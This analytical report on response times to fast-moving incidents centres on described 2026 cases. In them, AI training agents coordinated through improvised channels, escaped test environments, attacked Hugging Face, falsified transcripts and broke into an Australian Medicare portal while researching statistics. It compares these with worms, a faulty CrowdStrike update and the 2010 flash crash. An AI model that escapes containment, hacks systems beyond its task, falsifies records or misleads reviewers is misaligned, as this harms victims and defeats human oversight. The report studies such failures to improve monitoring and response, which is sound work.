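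The claim that the behaviour was new is also open to question. In May, METR had published a report, to which OpenAI contributed, on AI agents used inside the major companies. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that a single agent could break out of a test, although coordination among hundreds of agents was new.

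Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough. OpenAI shut down the server eight days later, and agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The stop would have needed to last until someone understood why the agents were cooperating. May was arguably the better opportunity. According to Willison's timeline, on 11 June OpenAI began training the model that led the attack, about two weeks after the team noticed the message board. The board and the unintended internet access were available while that model trained, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using such improvised channels. If someone had closed the board in May, the model might never have learned to use them.

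Other accounts raise questions that OpenAI has not answered. A July Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cites a source who described monitoring systems being disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack, and OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without naming them. After OpenAI published its report, thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised it for a lack of self-reflection about decision making and safety culture. The criticism seems fair on the central point, since OpenAI's report states that staff let the run continue on 27 June but not who was consulted, how long they took or what they thought would happen.

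The independent review could not fill that gap. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May and the response after 19 July. The 27 June decision fell within that period, but the review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, state that it cut nothing important apart from what they point out.

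The reviewers also had far too much material to read in six days at OpenAI's offices: around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the reviewers could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's judgement. Investigators in a faster emergency would face the same problem with less time to check.

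### OpenAI's changes to incident response

The first part of OpenAI's plan is detection. The company is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to training runs and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Paging at any hour seems to address a real weakness, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, though OpenAI does not blame the timing.

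The more important change is that OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The teams have pre-delegated authority to end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to find and halt every test of a given type across the company.

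OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the new rules would have allowed about an hour for notification and a decision, and the pause would have come in time. However, OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for, and the outside reviewers did not test the claim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the same report that the monitoring in July was inadequate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents, so the speed of the response will continue to matter.

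The rules might not have changed the response on 27 June. The responders quickly found an explanation for that day's alert, and a team in the same position might treat a test behaving strangely as a false alarm. Faster paging would not have prevented that mistake. A second part of the plan is meant to do so. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate according to severity, including attempts to get around barriers and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were present on 27 June. The plan also promises to name the teams that must take part in a response and to settle who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published the plan.

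The plan is vaguest about notifying people outside the company. It lists "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" among the decisions that need a clear owner, with no deadline and no mention of governments. In July, within about a day of the alert, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled. Outside researchers have since found other intrusions by agents linked to OpenAI, and Reuters reports that in at least one case the company learned of its involvement from the researchers.

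## The Medicare portal breach and the delay before detection

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records for other intrusions by its agents. It found that an agent had broken into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI therefore had to tell a foreign government what its agent had done, and its message arrived almost twelve weeks after the break-in.

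OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's public apology. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

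### Where the time went

The best record of the delay is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table uses its times, all in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Stage | Start and end | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to OpenAI's discovery | 19 June, 4–5 a.m., to 12 August | About 54 days |
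| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | About 29 days |
| Email to first reading at Services Australia | 10 September to 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to portal offline | 11 September to 15 September, 6 p.m. | Just over 4 days |

News reports, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, usually put the delay before notification at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the delay was 83 days. The date of discovery is less certain, because the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. TechRadar gives 11 August, which may be the same day by American time.

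The portal stayed open for about 88 days after the break-in. For about 61% of that time, OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in, and for about 33% it had noticed but said nothing. Services Australia's response took the remaining 6%.

OpenAI attributed its silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But its email still reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas OpenAI's apology of 28 September acknowledged that the model had retrieved some. Services Australia's briefing for its minister on 18 September repeated the mistake. OpenAI may have learned that the model had retrieved credentials only after sending the email, but in that case four weeks of checking had not settled the facts, and an earlier message with the same gaps would have been more useful.

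OpenAI also chose a slow channel, emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff missed the email on the day it arrived. They began assessing it on Friday afternoon, and the timeline records no further work until Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. OpenAI already had access to senior ministers when it sent the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

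Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for a flaw in an old statistics website. But the case mattered to the rest of the government because a foreign company's AI agent had broken in without anyone asking it to, and the rating did not reflect that. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day, an official in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had contacted the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw.

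The agent had already read the files in June, and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, so a warning after 12 August could not have prevented that. A warning could still have led to a fix before someone else exploited the flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the time attackers take to exploit a newly detected vulnerability has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI stayed silent for roughly 70 times that long. The comparison exaggerates the danger if nobody outside OpenAI knew about the flaw, but OpenAI could not be sure of that.

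### What the parliamentary inquiry heard

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) had reported another Australian case four days before the hearing.

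Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find any. Both companies supported mandatory reporting. They also conceded that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

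The committee sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

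On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review by government agencies. One is that it consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not defined "rapidly" in hours or days. It also has not published the full review, so the public cannot yet learn from it why the portal's own defences missed the agent.

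### Other disclosures in 2026

Anthropic and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their models, with fewer public dates.

| Case | Access | Company's discovery | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unclear | September |

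BZH Life, a Ukrainian news site, calls the Gemini case the first known escape of an AI from a controlled test into real systems, but Anthropic's earliest case appears to be older.

The Medicare case took 97 days from access to public disclosure. Anthropic's earliest case and Google's each took at least three months. Similar delays may reflect different failures. A 90-day delay calls for better monitoring if the company took 80 days to find the intrusion, but for a reporting deadline if it spent those 80 days waiting to disclose what it had found. Without discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell which failure fits Anthropic or Google, or check Orr's promise of notification within days against Anthropic's record. The victims may also have received private warnings well before the public disclosures.

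### Dwell time

For years, cybersecurity firms have tracked slow detection, usually by measuring dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a system before being discovered. The measure fits the Medicare case imperfectly, because the agent seems to have left long before anyone noticed, but it shows how often victims miss intruders who stay.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, in its annual M-Trends report. M-Trends 2025 put the global median at 11 days for 2024, compared with 10 days in 2023 and 416 days in 2011. Of the 2024 victims, 43% discovered the intrusion themselves and 57% first heard about it from someone else, sometimes the attackers. The median was 10 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves, 26 days when an outside party such as the police or a security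 company did, and five days when the attackers announced themselves.

Ransomware accounts for much of that last group. A ransomware gang locks a victim's files and demands payment, so it has to reveal itself to make money, while a spy has an incentive to stay hidden. A rise in ransomware can therefore lower the median without anyone getting better at finding spies. Suppose investigators find five intrusions after 3, 5, 11, 40 and 400 days, for a median of 11 days. If two ransomware attacks that each lasted four days are added, the median falls to five days, even though the original five intrusions took just as long to find.

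The median also doesn't reflect how long the worst cases last. In the original list, the mean is about 92 days, and the median would still be 11 days if the longest intrusion had lasted 1,000 days instead of 400. The figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, and by Kwon's account the Medicare breach might have been one of them.

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how long detection can take. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program. SolarWinds, the American company that makes Orion, began distributing the updates in March 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The security company FireEye found the back door that December while investigating a theft from its own network. SolarWinds later traced the hackers' first access to January 2019, almost two years before the discovery.

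The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected software the same night FireEye published its findings. Detection had taken about nine months from the first infected updates.

### Is detection the bottleneck?

SolarWinds is strong evidence that the speed of detection limits the speed of response to covert intrusions. A faster hotline or a clearer chain of command would have saved hours at most, while better detection could have saved months.

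The claim is only partly true in the Medicare case. Detection was the largest delay, but if OpenAI had noticed the access as it happened and then behaved exactly as it did, the portal would still have stayed open for about 35 days, rather than 88. If OpenAI had instead discovered the breach on 12 August and sent its email that day, the portal would have stayed open for about 60 days.

The claim fails for events that are visible at once. A power cut or a market crash needs no forensic search, but the people in charge may still lose hours working out the cause or finding someone with authority to act. In October 2026, several Australian government websites went down for urgent patching after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Since the researchers had already found the flaws, the agencies' speed depended on how quickly they could approve an outage and install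 the repair. Detection can also fail to lead to action. At OpenAI on 27 June, staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

Many emergencies have a hidden stage and a visible one. In a ransomware attack, for example, better detection helps most while the gang is still moving quietly through the network. Once the gang starts locking computers, the victim needs people who already have permission to disconnect machines.

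### Shortening each delay

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old training and test runs. Its wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Monitoring agents while they work would find breaches sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. Checking only for unexpected connections would probably have missed this agent, because its task was to look up public statistics online. The monitor would also have to detect when an agent starts attacking a website it is allowed to visit.

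Victims could also do more to detect breaches themselves. Albanese promised to investigate why government systems had failed to detect this one, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected platform. Outside detection is already routine in Australia. The Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But the directorate learned of this intrusion from the victim.

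A reporting deadline would shorten the second delay. Under a 24-hour rule like the one in the EU's NIS2 directive, OpenAI would have had to send its email about four weeks earlier. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten the 54 days before it, and it could discourage companies from searching old records because they would have to report any incidents they found. The Australian review partly addresses this by suggesting legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses early. It also suggests a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. That might make companies more careful, but it might also make their lawyers slower to approve a warning, so the protections would have to be clear enough for a company to rely on them in the first few hours.

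Deadlines also need enforcement. Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

The last delay is the easiest to shorten. Australia could give AI companies a contact point, staffed at all hours, that alerts the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the affected agency at the same time. Official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, already advises organisations to name an executive accountable for AI-related risks and to accept brief outages of internet-facing services while staff fix vulnerabilities. Services Australia's staff read OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon. If they had had permission to take a statistics website offline while they checked the claim, they could have closed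 the hole that evening instead of the following Tuesday.

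## Fast-spreading malware and faulty updates: Slammer, WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Software much simpler than an AI agent has crossed borders far faster than OpenAI's agents did. Slammer (2003), WannaCry and NotPetya (both 2017) were worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without a person's help. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in little more than an hour. All four did much of their damage before governments could have met to discuss them, so only people who already had the means to contain them could do so.

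### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an American emergency call centre lost its data terminals.

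The same researchers estimated the early growth in Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. During the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. If growth had continued at that pace from a single machine, then after t seconds

infected machines = 2^(t ÷ 8.5).

That gives about 130 machines after one minute and 18,000 after two. Reaching 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 138 seconds. Three-quarters of the vulnerable machines would still have been clean after two minutes, but all of them would have been infected 18 seconds later. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. At that speed, 16.2 doublings would take ten hours, long enough for people to wake up, read the news and install a patch.

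Slammer took several minutes longer than the formula suggests, for two reasons. It chose addresses at random, so as it spread, more and more of its attempts went to machines that were already infected. It also used up the network capacity it needed to spread. The whole worm fitted into one small packet and did not wait for a reply, so each copy sent packets as fast as its connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early on. After three minutes the copies together were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and many networks could carry no more.

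Within an hour, many network operators had set their routers to discard traffic to the port (a numbered channel for a type of traffic) that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the infection, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

The operators could filter their own networks without permission, and they were lucky that few important services used the port Slammer used. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had travelled through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. They concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

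### WannaCry

WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin, began to spread at about 9 a.m. British time on Friday 12 May 2017. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to a Europol figure quoted in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the official review for England's National Health Service (NHS).

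Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was meant to be on holiday, stopped WannaCry. He describes the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), on his blog, MalwareTech. He came home from lunch at about 2.30 p.m., obtained a sample of the worm and noticed that it tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain so that he could track infected machines, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. He did this no later than 6.23 p.m., so the response came between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the attack began.

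Hutchins did not know at first that registering the domain had stopped WannaCry. The worm tried the domain before encrypting files and shut itself down if it got an answer. A colleague who read the code mistakenly told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins then saw another researcher's post saying that the registration had stopped the worm, and he confirmed this by running the sample with the domain blocked. He could act before he understood the worm because registering domains was routine for him and anyone may register an unclaimed one. This was also risky, because a different worm could have been written to do more damage once the domain answered, as his colleague thought this one had.

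The government was slower. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, alerted the health ministry just after 1 p.m., four hours into the attack. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., and NHS Digital sent technical advice at 4.55 p.m. Smart writes that the emergency plan also started at 4 p.m., but the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) puts the start at 6.45 p.m., after Hutchins had registered the domain.

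The ministry had a response plan but had never tested it with local organisations. Hospitals reported the attack to different bodies, including the local police, and many could not receive instructions by email because they had lost their email or switched it off. The National Audit Office counted 46 hospital trusts (which run NHS hospitals) that were disrupted but did not report an infection. Some had shut down their systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late.

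On 25 April, 17 days before the WannaCry attack, NHS Digital advised NHS organisations to install a patch that Microsoft had released on 14 March. According to Smart, none of the 80 affected trusts had followed this advice. NHS Digital had no power to order them to install it.

Three days after Hutchins registered the domain, a new sample appeared with a different one, which a security company registered, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). Hutchins had warned that someone could remove the domain check altogether. The NHS's response lasted a week, during which it rebuilt machines at 595 family doctors' practices. It estimates that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

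### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry. Its makers put it into an update for Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of international companies that did business in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files.

NotPetya combined two tools, according to Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). EternalBlue, stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited the same Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. Mimikatz, which a French researcher created in 2011, collects passwords from a computer's memory. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected machine, NotPetya might be able to use the administrator's password to enter other machines, including fully patched ones. A company that had patched 99 out of 100 computers after WannaCry could still lose most of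 them.

This made NotPetya very fast inside a single company. At Maersk, the Danish shipping group, employees ran to unplug computers by hand while the screens around them went dark. There is no growth curve for NotPetya like the one for Slammer, because NotPetya spread mostly inside private networks. Moore and colleagues could observe Slammer because it sent packets to random addresses all over the internet.

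A researcher discovered that NotPetya would not run on a computer that already contained a certain file, but someone had to put the file on each machine. Nobody found a kill switch that would stop every copy, so each company had to use its authority over its own network to contain the malware.

In February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia. The White House said the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage and warned of "international consequences" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

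### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and a bug in the program that checks updates let it through. Windows computers crashed when they loaded the update. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

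Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That averages about 109,000 a minute, so a routine update affected as many machines every 41 seconds as Slammer is known to have infected in total. An update service can reach machines faster than a worm because it is already connected to its customers and doesn't have to search for them.

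The same service let CrowdStrike withdraw its own file without anyone's permission, and machines that connected after 05:27 were safe. But a crashed computer could not reliably download the correction. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file, which often had to be done in person.

The share of CrowdStrike's Windows software online returned to about 99% of its earlier level on 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). That was almost eleven days after CrowdStrike withdrew the update, or about 200 times as long as the update had been live. The percentage covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows customers, including those whose computers never crashed, so it may overstate how complete the repairs were.

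CrowdStrike had been releasing new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, but had not done the same for these smaller updates. It promised afterwards to stage them too. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, the mistake would have crashed about 85,000 computers.

### What governments did

No government slowed any of the four events in the first hour. Slammer had finished spreading by the end of that hour, and the English health ministry did not hear about WannaCry until three hours after that. The table shows how governments later responded to WannaCry, NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update. For Slammer, Moore and colleagues describe a response only by network operators, and their study found almost no clues to who wrote the worm.

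| Event | First day | First month | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WannaCry | NHS England declares a major incident; the FBI helps to warn victims outside Britain | The NHS repairs infected practices within a week | The US blames North Korea in December 2017; the EU imposes sanctions in July 2020 |
| NotPetya | Ukrainian ministries are among the victims | Ukrainian police seize the accounting software company's servers | The US and Britain blame Russia in February 2018; US sanctions follow in March 2018 and EU sanctions in July 2020 |
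| CrowdStrike | The US cyber agency warns that criminals are exploiting the outage | Owners of the machines carry out most repairs | There is no foreign attacker to blame |

Private operators did most of the containment work because they controlled the routers, the company networks and the update service. Even WannaCry's kill-switch domain was sold through private registrars. If a minister had learned of CrowdStrike's faulty update within five minutes, they could have done little beyond contacting the company.

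Governments did help with containment in less visible ways. Hutchins learned that WannaCry was serious from a British platform for sharing information about cyber threats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure nobody mistook his servers for the criminals', and it used his data to notify British victims. The FBI and Shadowserver, a nonprofit security group, used the data to notify victims elsewhere, and Hutchins worked with them through the night. Notification across borders took less than a day because it only meant sending a list of infected machines, without accusing any state or waiting for a reply.

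Who repaired the computers depended on who owned them. The state repaired the NHS's machines because the NHS is a public service, but businesses did most of the repairs after CrowdStrike's update, with help from hundreds of Microsoft engineers. Only states could attribute the attacks and impose sanctions, which took them between seven months and three years.

### Would the same methods stop an AI agent?

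WannaCry could not change its own code, so every copy tried the same domain and one discovery disabled them all. An AI agent can read an error message and try something else. OpenAI's agents got past the repairs to its server within hours. Malware that cannot adapt may still be hard to stop, as NotPetya showed, and human attackers adapt too. But whoever changed WannaCry's domain took three days to get the new version into circulation, and an agent monitoring its own progress might do it in minutes.

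Agents also produce output slowly. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins argues that language models are among the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He puts the output of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second. An average copy of Slammer tried 4,000 addresses a second, so an agent that reasoned about each target could not spread nearly as fast.

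An AI agent could write a worm, release it and revise the code whenever defenders found a weakness in it. Defenders would then face both the speed of a worm and the adaptability of an agent. Hutchins doubts that criminals will want this soon. He calculates that Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on the AI Security Institute's undefended test network cost $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and he thinks a criminal could hire several people for that. The newer version of the model succeeded twice as often, which would halve the cost per success if each attempt cost the same. Cost also matters less for an agent that has escaped, because someone else is paying for its computing.

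The best reason to think that operators could stop an AI agent is that it needs computing power. Slammer ran on its victims' machines and needed nothing from its author after it was released. An agent built on a large model has to keep sending requests to that model, which usually runs in a data centre belonging to the developer or a cloud company. If the provider closes the account or shuts down the model, every agent that depends on it stops too, however inventive it is. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this, because it weakened sharply once many of the agents had stopped.

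A provider can only cut off what it knows about and controls. Even after attribution, OpenAI took nine days to find the last known version of its model. Nobody can withdraw a model that anyone may download, or one that a thief is running on stolen hardware. An agent may also leave behind ordinary programs that keep running without it. At OpenAI, a second group of agents used material that the first group had left behind. In 2003, Moore and colleagues raised a similar worry about worms: if a worm stopped spreading after ten minutes, it could have stayed hidden on 75,000 machines and done harm later.

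An accident involving a widely used AI model might look more like CrowdStrike's update than like a worm. Suppose thousands of companies let one model pay their bills, and a new version starts paying each bill twice. The developer could restore the old version within minutes, but each company would still have to find its own duplicate payments and get the money back. Releasing the new version to a few customers first would limit the damage, as it would have for CrowdStrike.

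Shutting down a model could cause serious harm. Network operators were willing to block Slammer's port because hardly anyone needed it. OpenAI could halt an internal test with little effect on anyone else, but shutting down a model that helps run hospitals would be more like blocking all web traffic. The provider might want proof before acting, and gathering it could take longer than the emergency lasts. Providers could reduce the harm by preparing to cut off single accounts, or to stop a model from taking actions while still letting it answer questions.

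Whoever receives the warning also needs the authority to act on it. MalwareTech observes that the security staff who first see an intrusion often cannot disconnect anything themselves, and that getting from alert to repair can take days. An intruder who needs half an hour to move to a second machine will do so before they can respond, even if software processes the alert in a millisecond. A government that discovers a foreign AI agent in its networks faces the same problem if it sends its warning through an embassy, because the people who can stop the agent work for the provider.

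## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

Share and futures exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far too quickly, even if no one yet knows why. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which automated trading made worse, a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped one market for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. American regulators later introduced automatic halts across the whole share market, and several other proposals now apply the idea to AI.

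### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The main account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Its executive summary gives the times of the worst moments to the second. All times here are p.m., New York time.

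The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and traders used it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

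At 2:32, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified the company to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. The program was designed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Their resales raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if volume doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program's target rose from 4,500 to 9,000, even if nobody new wanted to keep the contracts.

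The E-mini price fell about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44. Some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which drove share prices down too. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

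The CME's breaker tripped at 2:45:28. Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that the E-mini's price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. The breaker was meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the breaker paused trading if a chain would have taken the E-mini outside a permitted range of six points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new price, as it did at the start of each day.

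Trading resumed at 2:45:33. According to Duffy, the E-mini rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The original sell program was still running, and it sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising. The halt had therefore given buyers five seconds to come back without removing the source of the selling. Buyers might have come back anyway, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell, but the rebound also starts from the pause in SEC (2010) slides.

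The pause did not cover individual shares, where a separate crisis began at about 2:45. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to restart. Some firms went back to trading by hand, and many withdrew. With few serious buyers left, sell orders reached stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that dealers post to satisfy a rule and never expect anyone to accept. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most were back at sensible prices by 3:00.

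After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, which were all those made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. level. Trades below that threshold stood, even a sale at a 59% discount. Part of the harm window stayed open for hours after the crash because the exchanges could still undo the most extreme trades, whereas a hospital cannot undo the theft of its records.

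### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed defended its order by saying it made up about 1% of the day's E-mini volume, an amount the market normally absorbed, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. But the speed of the sale matters more than its share of the day's trading. An earlier program from the same company took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, while this one finished in about 20 minutes.

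High-frequency traders were also suspected early on. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by account, and found that the statistical link between these firms' trading and the price did not change significantly during the fall, though it did for slower dealers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues had concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the best prices ahead of everyone else. Over the three days before the crash, these firms made about 34% of purchases that accepted a seller's price, but 58% of those just before a price rise. So traders can contribute to a crash without changing their usual behavior.

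In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. On the day of the crash, his software kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever they came close to being traded. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) put his financial penalties at more than $38 million. He had already spent four months in jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

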